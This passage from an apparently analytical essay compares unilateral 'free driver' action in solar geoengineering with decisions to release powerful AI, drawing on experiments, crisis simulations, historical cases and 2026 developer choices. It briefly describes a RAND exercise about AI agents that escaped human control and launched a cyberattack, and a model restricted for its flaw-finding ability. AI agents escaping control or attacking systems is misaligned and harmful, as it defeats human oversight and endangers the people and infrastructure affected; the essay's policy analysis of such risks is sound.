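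The ban on talking between teams is a more serious limitation. In earlier experiments on bargaining over harmful side effects, people typically reached an efficient deal when they could talk freely and did much worse when they could not. Diplomats and company executives can talk for years, so the modest results may underestimate what payments could achieve. But real negotiators must deal with secret offers, unknown preferences and promises that no software enforces.

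### When one player can gamble for the whole group

In all of these games, the players know exactly what each level will do. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, instead studied a technology that could fail. Students in groups of four faced a disaster that would take all their tokens. Each token paid into a shared fund protected 1 percent of what every member had left, so a fund of 100 gave complete protection. In some sessions, if the fund fell short, any one member could deploy the technology for free. If it worked, everyone in the group kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them.

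Players knew the odds and deployed in 80 percent of individual choices when success was 90 percent likely. The figure fell to 15 percent at even odds and 3 percent when the chance of success was 30 percent. At a 10 percent chance of success, it was 7 percent, or 6 choices out of 88. One deployment was enough to affect the whole group, and at those odds it would probably ruin everyone, including the person responsible. If the four members chose independently, the chance that at least one of them deployed would be 1 − 0.932⁴, or about 25 percent. This calculation is not in the paper and depends on very few choices, but it shows how a low rate of individual deployment can create a much larger risk for the group when any member can act alone.

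The threat of deployment also led people to spend more on prevention beforehand. Groups filled the fund in 29 percent of rounds when someone might deploy the technology and in 8 percent when the technology did not exist. A model of self-interested players predicts no increase. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people paid more because they feared a rogue player. The effect disappeared when the technology was 90 percent likely to work, presumably because few players then minded its use. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, which reports an earlier experiment by Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, also found that the threat of geoengineering increased spending on prevention, in that case among players who wanted different amounts of geoengineering.

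For AI, this suggests modest hope when others can remove the free driver's reason to act. A company considering sending agents to repair strangers' computers without permission would have less reason to do so if the owners, alarmed by the idea, repaired the computers themselves. The same reaction would not stop a developer who wanted customers or power.

The players in the gambling game all had the same information, so they did not face the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers considered hypothetical cases, and in others, members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

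The participants often acted as soon as their own information made acting look slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. This is roughly the rule that produces the unilateralist's curse in theory, and it led them to act too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes declined to do things that looked beneficial. The first tendency was usually stronger, though fear of responsibility reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

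Older experiments also suggest that people make some allowance for what others know. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study of juries by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which a guilty verdict had to be unanimous. Individual jurors took some account of the situations in which their own vote would matter, as the theory predicts, but the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well.

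If the findings of Lewis and colleagues hold outside the laboratory, the unilateralist's curse should be weakest among the few companies that can build the strongest models, and stronger among the thousands of people who can use a model once its weights are public. But fear of responsibility does little to deter someone who can leak a model anonymously, and a company may overcome it by persuading itself that a rival would have released something similar anyway. The AI researchers in these studies were also responding to imagined cases, with no employer, investors or competitor to consider.

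### From students to developers and states

The Bologna and Wyoming students overprovided even though they stood to earn only a few euros or dollars and had no ideology or enemy to motivate them. So it would be unwise to count on a developer or state to consider others' interests if it wants more of an intervention than they do and can act alone at little cost. Real actors do face more restraints than the students did, including regulators, voters, employees and possible retaliation by other means.

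Each round in the free-driver games started afresh, so a group that overshot could do better in the next one. If the level could never come down, as with published model weights, every group would have ended at the highest level it reached in any round, and the averages above would understate the overshoot. The students also improved with practice, which a developer deciding whether to release an unprecedented system would not have.

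The results on countermeasures apply to fewer AI interventions, because most cannot be offset in adjustable amounts. Competing propaganda campaigns may be an exception. If only the United States and China were involved, the results from pairs would be the better guide, and the main danger would be wasteful escalation. If several governments and companies launched campaigns independently, the results from groups of six would be more relevant, and even attempts at restraint could make the combined effect harder to control.

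In the gambling game, a disaster meant losing the tokens from a single round. Leaders who feared for their country's survival might be far more careful than the students, or they might take risks that nobody would take for money. The free-driver games also had no prize for being first, and a team that wanted 10 was happy to let someone else pay for it. In the experiment on an idealised AI race, by contrast, participants competed to win and took more risks when they were behind. An AI developer may both want more than others do and fear that a rival will get there first, so it could behave more extremely than the free drivers in Bologna.

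## Scenario exercises and simulated negotiations

The Bologna students knew what every level would cost them, but ministers in a real crisis would first have to argue about what was happening and what they wanted. Scenario exercises include that argument, which laboratory games leave out. Some are written stories about a possible future, which a group then discusses. In others, called tabletop exercises or crisis simulations, people play governments or companies and respond to events that the organisers have prepared. The players usually have no money at stake, and some games have no score. *Who Controls the Climate?* (Kesting and Smolinski, 2026) presents a negotiation over geoengineering of this kind.

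Organisers run these exercises to learn which moves occur to experts and where plans fail. Morrison (2026), in *Wargame targets 'imagination gap' over security risks from climate change*, reports on one that brought together security experts, policymakers and humanitarians. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) says that a game can identify critical decision points and gaps in research. *What if someone just does it?* (2021) expects only limited guidance on how to keep future leaders out of a bad situation, or how to reduce the risks if they end up in one.

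These exercises do not yield probabilities, because a few dozen volunteers are not a sample of the world's future leaders and the organisers choose the crisis. If a game ends in war, though, people who know the subject have found a path to war on which each step looked reasonable to them.

### Three negotiations without an agreement

The most recent simulations about solar geoengineering come from a project led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, paid for it as part of a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, under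 conditions resembling today's international tensions.

The players failed to agree on a framework for governing stratospheric particles in any of the three simulations. Strategic competition and state sovereignty drove the talks, not concern about the climate. States exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. A would-be free driver could use the same tactic to build up much of the necessary equipment and knowledge before having to admit that it intended to deploy.

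The other players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on, and misinformation spread unchecked. Countries that could not produce or verify evidence themselves were at a disadvantage. Mark Symes, who directs the ARIA programme, concludes that evidence alone will not resolve political disagreements, though decisions made without independent evidence would be worse. Pooling evidence helps actors who share a goal, but these players mostly had different goals or feared one another.

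Three failures are weak evidence about how real talks would go. Even if such negotiations succeeded half the time, three in a row would all fail one time in eight. The players also had only two days, while diplomats have years. In addition, the team set out to study conflict. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), the programme entry for a discussion at a British conference on international relations, says that the workshops investigated decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* argues that researchers should study the technology as an instrument of power as well as a response to climate change. So the organisers built the rivalry into the game. They presumably did not tell anyone to ignore the scientists, so the finding that players did so is more informative than the finding that they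 competed.

### Four crises set in 2036

The same project also produced four written scenarios. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), its researchers held more than 100 interviews and ran workshops for another 130 people, while a separate group of 22 experts identified the most important factors and how they affected each other. All four scenarios assume that emissions stay close to their current path until 2036, so that cooling the planet is still under consideration. In ARIA's summaries, none of the four crises starts with a sunshade already in place.

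In one scenario, an international agreement on restraint, in effect a moratorium, comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. Such a test can cause a crisis even if it produces no noticeable cooling, because other governments have to decide whether it is science or the first step of a programme, and whether the company's own government is behind it.

The third scenario concerns an Arctic research programme that misinformation could destabilise, even if there is no free driver and people only believe there is one. In the fourth, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and no one can verify the claim. This seems to conflict with SRM360's view that other countries would notice the aircraft and airbases well in advance. Both could be right, since satellite images can show how many aircraft a government has but not what it intends to do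 with a small fleet that it describes as a research project.

The Centre draws six observations from the scenarios. One, which bears directly on the free-driver problem, is that independent monitoring is useful to every country, whatever it thinks of geoengineering, because supporters and opponents both need to know who is doing what in the atmosphere. Another is that the experts consistently paired defensible deployment with faster cuts in emissions, and did not judge deployment plausible without them. This is harder to apply to a free driver, which does not need the rest of the world to find its action defensible. A government might deploy because it had failed to cut emissions and faced a deadly heatwave.

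### From deployment to a blamed drought

Fewer published scenarios cover one state cooling the planet while another tries to stop it. *Avoiding Atmospheric Anarchy* (Morrissey, 2024) names four features of geoengineering that could raise tension between states: a country can act alone, the cost is low, outsiders may be unsure what is being deployed, and others may be able to counter it. The paper's four speculative scenarios differ in whether countermeasures exist and whether the deploying state can control its intervention.

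If the state can control its cooling, these worlds match the free-driver and clash models. Poor control makes matters worse, with or without countermeasures. A state that cannot control its sunshade cannot credibly promise to limit the harm, and its opponents may mistake an accident for a decision. Opponents without a countermeasure can only put up with the effects, apply pressure or use force.

Popular Science's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* describes one such scenario. China and the West put up a sulphur sunshade together, and people elsewhere blame them for every flood and fire. After about five years, scientists begin to realise that the side effects are much worse than they expected. The Asian and African monsoons bring less and less rain, and drought disrupts the food supply of billions of people. After ten years, pressure from the damaged countries forces China and the West to stop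 to avert a war, despite protests from their own scientists. The sulphur is gone within two years, and the warming it had masked returns.

In this story, blame could arise even if the sunshade did no harm. Suppose that the monsoon fails in a region one year in ten without any intervention. A harmless sunshade would still have a 41 percent chance of coinciding with at least one failure in its first five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Across ten such regions with independent failures, the chance would be over 99 percent.

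Suppose the sunshade does some harm and raises the yearly risk from 10 to 15 percent. It would then cause a third of the failures, but nobody could tell which ones. People would need more than a century of records to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence, so they would have to argue from climate models and about whose models to trust. In the simulations, countries without their own experts were at a disadvantage in those arguments.

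A countermeasure would change what happens next, as in this continuation, which is a composite rather than a published scenario. State A has been cooling the planet for three years when the monsoon fails in state B. A says the monsoon also failed at times before the cooling began. B's government cannot ask its hungry citizens to wait for better evidence of the cause, so it starts releasing a gas that warms the planet. A sees the temperature rise but does not know whether B means to cancel some or all of the cooling, so it increases its own cooling as a precaution. The warming may not bring back the rain, and a third country that suffers a heatwave can blame B for releasing the gas or A for provoking B.

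The two could still reach a deal. A might agree to limit its cooling and offer to pay a third of B's losses after every failed monsoon, whatever the cause. On average, the payments would equal the harm done by the sunshade, and nobody would have to prove what caused a particular drought. A and B would still have to agree on the one-third share, but because it depends on average risk, they could settle it before the next disaster, while neither government was under pressure to find someone to blame.

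### Exercises on competition in AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, the best-known game about an AI race, players act as the governments of the United States and China and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got fixed rules the next year. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was important because rivals could erase a lead by stealing the technology behind it, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

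RAND runs shorter exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour games of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND says participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and must recommend a response to a crisis.

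*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games about a race to AGI. The players first learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company has passed a performance threshold that it calls AGI and wants direct government support.

Players responded to the same news by recommending opposite policies, depending on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage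 for an understanding with China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the first camp would have a high W, the winner's advantage, and the last a high C, the cost of losing control.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI games ended in unilateral deployment, conflict or agreement. *Two Moonshots* could not provide one because it ends with a recommendation to the president and China's decision is scripted. The games can show what might lead American officials to race or resort to sabotage, but not how China would respond.

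Other RAND exercises start after something has gone wrong. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games about a cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games, with 119 participants, about a virus created with AI. The proposals from the second exercise include tracking the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving early warning of outbreaks. These would help a government respond to a free driver's release but would not prevent it.

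RAND has also published eight written scenarios about AGI and world order. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. The writers could choose the ending, so the scenario does not refute Tan's prediction that such an accident would not slow the race.

### Attribution, warning time and companies

In a crisis, attribution means establishing who acted and whether the act caused the harm. With a full-sized sunshade, it should be easy to tell who deployed it but very hard to tell whether it caused the harm. A cyberattack by AI agents is closer to the reverse, because the damage might be obvious while investigators tried to work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or nobody was directing the agents. A mistake in either direction could be harmful. If the agents had escaped, a government that retaliated against a foreign state would be attacking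 a country whose help it might need to shut them down.

Publishing model weights can also raise the attribution problem found in the climate case. Everybody may know who released a model, but it can be hard to tell whether a later attacker used it or would have succeeded without it, because cyberattacks happened before the release, just as droughts happened before any climate intervention.

The two fields also differ in how long the players have to act. Eos, a science magazine, points out that a sunshade, unlike a nuclear weapon, would work slowly enough to leave time for talks. In *Two Moonshots*, the players believed they might have a year, and how quickly they wanted to act depended on how much time they thought was left. A threat of sabotage like MAIM would have to work within that time. If a company already holds a dangerous model and decides to publish it, there may be no time to convene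 the meeting that RAND simulates.

Companies have a much larger part in the AI exercises. A company could hardly run a sunshade against its own government's wishes, so the company in the Centre's scenario matters mainly because of how governments might react to its test. In *Two Moonshots*, the company already has the technology, and the government has to decide whether to believe the company's claims about it. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. Otherwise, a company seeking public money or protection from regulators could help start a race by exaggerating what it had built.

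### How the design shapes the result

Many of the players' conclusions follow from the organisers' assumptions. *Using strategic foresight to bridge the SRM science-diplomacy divide* (Scharf and Lavery, 2025), a presentation about the Centre's project, started from the premise that geopolitics and weakening international cooperation would shape decisions about geoengineering. The published scenarios then led to the observation that politics may drive those decisions more than climate science. That may well be true, but the scenarios are not independent evidence for it. *Intelligence Rising* similarly gives every player the goal of developing transformative AI, so it cannot show whether governments would choose to race.

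Organisers can test for this by changing one assumption and playing again. For example, they could run *Two Moonshots* with a Chinese deadline of five years instead of 12 months, or with real people playing the Chinese leadership. They can also keep the scenario and change the players. In the exercise described in *What if someone just does it?*, held at a summer school in Banff, Canada, in 2019, about sixty people from sixteen countries worked in eight teams, with two teams on each of the four scenarios. If two teams reach different outcomes from the same starting point, the outcome depends at least partly on the players.

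An exercise about sabotaging a rival's AI could teach the rival what to hide, and officials who repeatedly practise responding to a foreign sunshade may come to see all research on the subject as a weapons programme. Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting people with different priorities. The Centre found that climate specialists and security specialists are discussing geoengineering separately. It warns that if people concerned about fairness and future generations stay out of the defence and commercial discussions, the participants will define the problem without them.

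## Case record: climate, ocean and biological interventions

Outside crisis exercises, a few people and governments have put material into the sea, the sky or a wild population, or prepared to, without the agreement of others it might affect.

| Case | Who acted | Cost | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit virus, New Zealand, 1997 | Farmers, in secret | Almost nothing | The government, which had refused permission | The virus spread, and the government legalised its use |
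| Iron in the Pacific, 2012 | A company owned by a Haida village | About C$2.5 million | Canada's environment minister, other Haida leaders, many scientists | Nobody stopped the release, but the company did not repeat it |
| Make Sunsets, since 2022 | A tiny start-up | Small | Mexico, the US environment agency | Launches moved from Mexico to the United States |
| Stardust Solutions, since 2023 | A start-up with large investors | $75 million raised | Critics of private development | No deployment; the company wants governments as customers |
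| Project West Ford, 1961–63 | The US Air Force | Two space launches | Astronomers, the Soviet Union | The second launch succeeded |

### The virus that got out

In the 1990s, rabbits were ruining pasture on New Zealand's South Island, and farmers wanted to import the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. The virus had escaped from an island research station in Australia in 1995 and killed rabbits across much of the mainland. In July 1997, New Zealand officials refused permission, partly because they doubted it would work well there. By late August, rabbits in Central Otago were dying of the disease. Somebody had smuggled the virus in, and farmers were putting the organs of infected rabbits through kitchen blenders and spreading the mixture on bait. Officials tried to contain the outbreak but found the virus in too many places. Within weeks, the government legalised spreading the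 virus.

Within one country, this was a nearly pure case of free driving. Releasing the virus cost almost nothing, people disagreed about whether to do it, and nobody could undo it. Owners of pet rabbits could vaccinate them, but no one could keep the disease out of the countryside. The official refusal worked only as long as every farmer obeyed it. Even the farmers benefited less than they had hoped, because many rabbits survived a weak dose or an early infection and became immune. As far as is publicly known, nobody was prosecuted for bringing the virus in.

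### Iron for salmon

In July 2012, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii. The village of Old Massett owned the company and paid for the project. Iron is scarce in that part of the ocean, so adding it can set off a bloom of phytoplankton, the microscopic organisms at the bottom of the food chain. The villagers hoped the bloom would feed salmon. They also hoped to sell carbon credits, since phytoplankton take in carbon dioxide and carry some of the carbon down when they die and sink.

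Scientists had tested the idea on a smaller scale. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which the oceanographer Victor Smetacek and his team added several tons of iron sulphate to the sea near Antarctica, producing a bloom that began to sink. As a reason for caution, the article also notes that fertilizer runoff from farms has caused toxic blooms that harm fisheries and public health.

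Most people learned of the Haida release from newspapers three months later. Canada's environment minister said his department had not approved it, and leaders of the wider Haida nation called the risks to the sea unacceptable. Investigators searched the company's offices in 2013, but no charges are publicly known to have followed. Some salmon catches in the region were very large that year, but catches vary so much that nobody could show the iron was responsible.

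The project's chief scientist, the American businessman Russ George, had tried something similar in 2007, when his company Planktos announced plans to release iron near the Galápagos Islands. Environmental groups campaigned against the plan, investors who had heard the objections did not fund it, and Planktos gave up in 2008. The later project went ahead with money from one village, and few outsiders knew about it in time to object.

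### Balloons for sale

Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, launched two balloons in Mexico in 2022, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He then founded Make Sunsets, which sold "cooling credits" at $10 per gram of gas released. In January 2023, Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, objecting that Iseman had neither given notice nor obtained consent. The company continued its launches in the United States, and in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them, including where the company got the gas.

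Tennessee and Florida have gone further and banned deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Legislators in many other states introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate it. A company that needs only a field and a few balloons can avoid a state ban by driving to another state, as Make Sunsets avoided Mexico's objections by crossing a border. Lack of money may limit the company more than these bans do. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

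In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, Iseman says nobody asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and concludes that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". He is right that people who burn fossil fuels impose the effects on others without their consent. But his argument would equally justify anyone changing the climate to a temperature they preferred, including a country that released methane because it wanted a warmer world.

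His balloons don't show what happens when someone actually changes the climate. Even if each carried a kilogram of gas, putting up a million tons a year would take about a billion balloons and, at the original price, cost customers $10 trillion a year. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, by Reynolds and Wagner, considers whether non-state actors such as environmental groups could together provide cooling with many small balloons. Larger balloons would reduce the number needed, but a movement big enough to launch them would be hard to hide and easy to interrupt at the gas supplier.

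### A company that wants a government to ask

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particles to use instead of sulphur. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants to sell to governments and that critics warn of the risks. The company has said that the decision to deploy belongs to governments and that it would act only under their authority.

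That condition rules out a launch on the company's own initiative, but a single government could satisfy it. The other countries whose climate would change get no say. Stardust could also revise this promise. Its investors will presumably profit only if someone buys the technology, so the company has reason to look for a willing state and make the purchase easier. In Barrett's terms, Stardust is trying to lower C, the cost of the project, for some future free driver.

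Horton and colleagues consider sulphur the only material with a clear path to deployment, and say that solid particles need successful research first. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, by Hack, McNeill and colleagues, notes that solid minerals might damage the ozone layer less than sulphate does, but that most modelling focuses on ideal deployments and so overlooks practical constraints.

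Some commentary on this subject comes from people with a stake in it. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. One of its four authors, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust, which makes engineered particles. The Centre for Future Generations found that better measurement would help opponents as well as supporters, but Stardust also gains if the world accepts that measurement requires such particles. Governments would need instruments, and people to interpret the readings, that are independent of the seller.

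### When a superpower goes ahead

The farmers, the village and the start-ups were all weaker than the governments that objected to them. In 1959, by contrast, the US Air Force commissioned Project West Ford to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit, forming a ring around the Earth that could reflect military radio signals in wartime. Horton and colleagues recount how astronomers in several countries protested that the ring would interfere with their work. The first launch, in 1961, failed to release the needles properly. The Soviet Union then threatened to destroy any second experiment by launching needles in the opposite direction. The United States apparently did not believe the threat, and its second launch, in May 1963, succeeded in forming the ring.

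This is one of the closest real cases to a threatened counter-intervention, and the threat did not deter. That fits Parker's argument that such a threat works only if the other side believes it. But the stakes were low, because the needles were due to burn up within a few years and communications satellites soon made them obsolete. The two countries later accepted a duty to consult others before such experiments that gave no one a veto.

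Atmospheric nuclear tests spread fallout over many countries that had no say in them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop, but France and China did not join them. France moved its tests underground in 1974, after years of protest and lawsuits by Australia and New Zealand, and China followed in 1980. Secret American help with underground testing also contributed to France's move, and Horton and colleagues cite circumstantial evidence that the United States helped China too. Both countries could stop polluting the air without giving up their weapons programmes. A determined free driver may be more easily persuaded by a less harmful way to get what it wants than by a demand to stop.

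None of these cases shows what a state would do with a working sunshade. Nobody has attempted a planetary-scale deployment, and neither the iron nor the balloons had any measurable effect on global temperature. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a company that sells credits needs publicity, while someone who considers a release and drops the idea after talking to a lawyer leaves no record. The cases can therefore show how particular restraints failed, but not how often people who could act alone decide against it.

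### How cheap is a sunshade?

Much of the theory of free driving assumes that one actor can easily afford the intervention. Weitzman cited an estimate of about $8 billion a year, and Horton and colleagues put a large programme in the tens of billions. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* gives a newer estimate for the aircraft used in stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A small company called Iris Aero has designed an unmanned aircraft around an engine already on the market. The company says that it could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million, and that a larger partner could have the design ready for mass production after another three years and $1 billion.

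Lifting a million tons of material a year would take 267 of these aircraft, each flying twice a day, 250 days a year. The fleet would cost $5.34 billion to buy and about $930 million a year to fly. But cooling the planet by about 1°C would take at least ten times as much material. A fleet ten times as large would have 2,670 aircraft and, if costs rose in proportion, would cost $53 billion to buy and $9.3 billion a year to fly. Spreading the purchase over twenty years brings the total to about $12 billion a year. This estimate is a rough extension of the company's figures and leaves out the cost of airbases, material and insurance.

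Weitzman's figure was therefore probably too low, but not absurdly so. The cost is still small relative to a large state's budget, though not to a start-up's. Stardust's $75 million would not pay for the two prototypes, let alone a fleet.

The low estimate comes from a company that might one day sell the aircraft. A climate engineering group at the University of Chicago paid for the study. Its founding director, David Keith, joined Joshua Horton and Wake Smith in writing the 2025 paper on who could deploy. Smith has endorsed the new design as buildable, and Horton contributes to SRM360. These experts may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people without such ties. Smith's endorsement is somewhat reassuring because the new design undercuts his own earlier one, which had a 15-year development plan and relied on an engine that the US military probably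 would not sell.

### Who could keep it going

Paying for a sunshade is the easiest requirement to meet. Horton and colleagues worked out the other requirements for a rapid 1°C cooling, which help explain why the Salata Institute reported in November 2026 that rogue players were unlikely to take control.

| Requirement | Who meets it |
|---|---|
| Money | Major economies, and perhaps the largest companies and richest people |
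| An industry able to build the aircraft | The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India, Canada and Brazil |
| Airbases at suitable latitudes in both hemispheres | Six of those ten now; India's location may be good enough, and the other three might gain access |
| Enough power to continue against strong opposition | The United States and China |

The new aircraft could change the second row slightly. Horton told SRM360 that building a fleet might now take five years instead of ten. The engine is available off the shelf, but a rogue state would need someone to sell it several hundred. Horton added that the engine's maker is embedded in the defence industries of the United States and Britain, which would still limit who could start.

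The programme also has to keep running, because the particles fall out within about two years (Climate Systems Engineering initiative, *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane*, 2026). A person with $200 billion who spent $20 billion a year would run out of money in ten years, when stopping had become dangerous. Opponents who failed to stop the programme at the start could try again every year.

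The threat of retaliation rules out more potential deployers than any other constraint. Horton and colleagues imagine India cooling the planet against the wishes of both the United States and China. China could cut off the ingredients on which India's large pharmaceutical industry depends. It could also press Russia, which maintains much of India's military equipment, to withhold spare parts. Either superpower could attack India's digital infrastructure. None of these measures would involve shooting down an aircraft. A government that foresaw them would probably not start deployment. A company would be no safer, because its host state would face the same pressure.

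All this concerns an extreme programme, which Horton and colleagues do not consider sensible. More countries could carry out a smaller one. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified aircraft could be used for deployment near the poles, where the stratosphere begins at a lower altitude. Keith thinks a modest programme with aircraft like Iris Aero's could begin within a couple of years, whereas a large one might take a couple of decades to start. A million tons a year would cool the planet by very roughly 0.1°C, about as much as the temperature varies naturally from one year to the next. A middle power that did this would have little control over the global temperature, but it could still set off the accusations and countermoves described in the crisis exercises, especially if a drought soon followed.

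### Why a state might want to

Early worries focused on rogue actors. The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) asked what would happen if a rogue state or individual hijacked the technology. If only two states can sustain a large programme against opposition, their intentions matter more than those of rogue actors. The Wire China (2022) quotes a 2021 US intelligence estimate of an "increasing chance" of countries testing and deploying large-scale geoengineering unilaterally. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that Washington and Beijing are beginning to treat modifying the atmosphere as a national security matter.

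Lazard's November 2026 collection for the Carnegie Endowment tries to work out what particular governments and industries want. Its six articles infer these interests from public information, and their conclusions are provisional because the interests are still forming. These governments and industries seem to want strategic advantage, which makes it harder to predict their actions from how much warming hurts them. Nielsen (2025) likewise describes large-scale deployment as a new source of geopolitical influence.

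Prestige could have the same effect. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme that few others could manage would signal a country's power, which makes bigger deployments more likely. In Weitzman's model, prestige would act like the private gain of a company that profits from a release, and could lead a state to cool the planet further than it would otherwise choose. It would also weaken the case for paying states not to deploy, since a country that wants to be seen to lead may refuse the money.

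However, geoengineering is unpopular in the United States, one of the two countries that could do the most with it. McBride (2025), in *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States*, describes resistance in both parties. People working on geoengineering are also deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), which covered a meeting of more than 250 of them in Reykjavik in October 2026. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by two staff members of a non-profit that works on public deliberation about geoengineering, reports that some participants pressed to move faster with fewer constraints. It also reports that newcomers with money are arriving quickly, while many of those with the most at stake cannot afford to take part on equal terms.

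### Restraints that software lacks

Several of the obstacles to a sunshade have no equivalent when someone releases a powerful AI model that already exists, although this is an inference from the cases. Building such a model is more like building a fleet, because other people can refuse to supply the chips, data centres and electricity.

Once an AI model exists, its holder can publish the weights without an engine maker, airbase or gas supplier. The holder's effort doesn't limit the effect either, because other people can make a million identical copies of one uploaded file at their own expense. With Iseman's balloons, the cooling was proportional to the amount of sulphur dioxide released.

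If Make Sunsets goes bankrupt, its launches will stop and whatever gas it has put up will soon be gone, whereas copies of a published AI model will still work after its developer goes bankrupt.

The rabbit virus is therefore a better guide to such a release than the aircraft are. It was easy to carry, it multiplied without further help, and the authorities found it only after many people had it. The comparison is not exact, because a model, unlike the virus, spreads when people choose to copy and run it. Large models also need expensive hardware, and governments could still regulate the companies that rent it out. But New Zealand's best chance to keep the virus out was at the border, and the equivalent for a model is the developer's own computers, before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

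## Case record: AI developers' decisions in 2026

Several times in 2026, an AI developer had a capability that could affect everyone's security and had to decide whether to release it, describe it or keep it secret. The record is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. As with the climate cases, it leaves out anyone who held back without saying so. None of the cases comes close to a pivotal act. The most serious ones involved widely used software or ciphers, but nobody set out to disable other developers.

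### A hacking model for invited users

On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

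The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the programme's members. These organisations maintain software that much of the world runs, so people who had no say in the programme could still get its repairs through ordinary updates. But Anthropic decided who could join, and each member added another place where access could leak.

Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a description without putting the model on sale. The description showed defenders what to expect, but it also advertised the company's lead. InfoQ (2026) reports that commenters in an online discussion asked whether the warnings were marketing and recalled GPT-2, an earlier language model that OpenAI had withheld. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber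 capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws but finds its practical advantage in discovering them unclear.

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, but two young researchers published their own copy in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

Anthropic's restriction lasted 63 days. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. WaveSpeed quotes its earlier statement that its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". Preventing misuse now depended on the safeguards instead of limited membership. Because Fable 5 is a hosted service, Anthropic can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, though withdrawal would not undo an attack already prepared with its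 help. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July.

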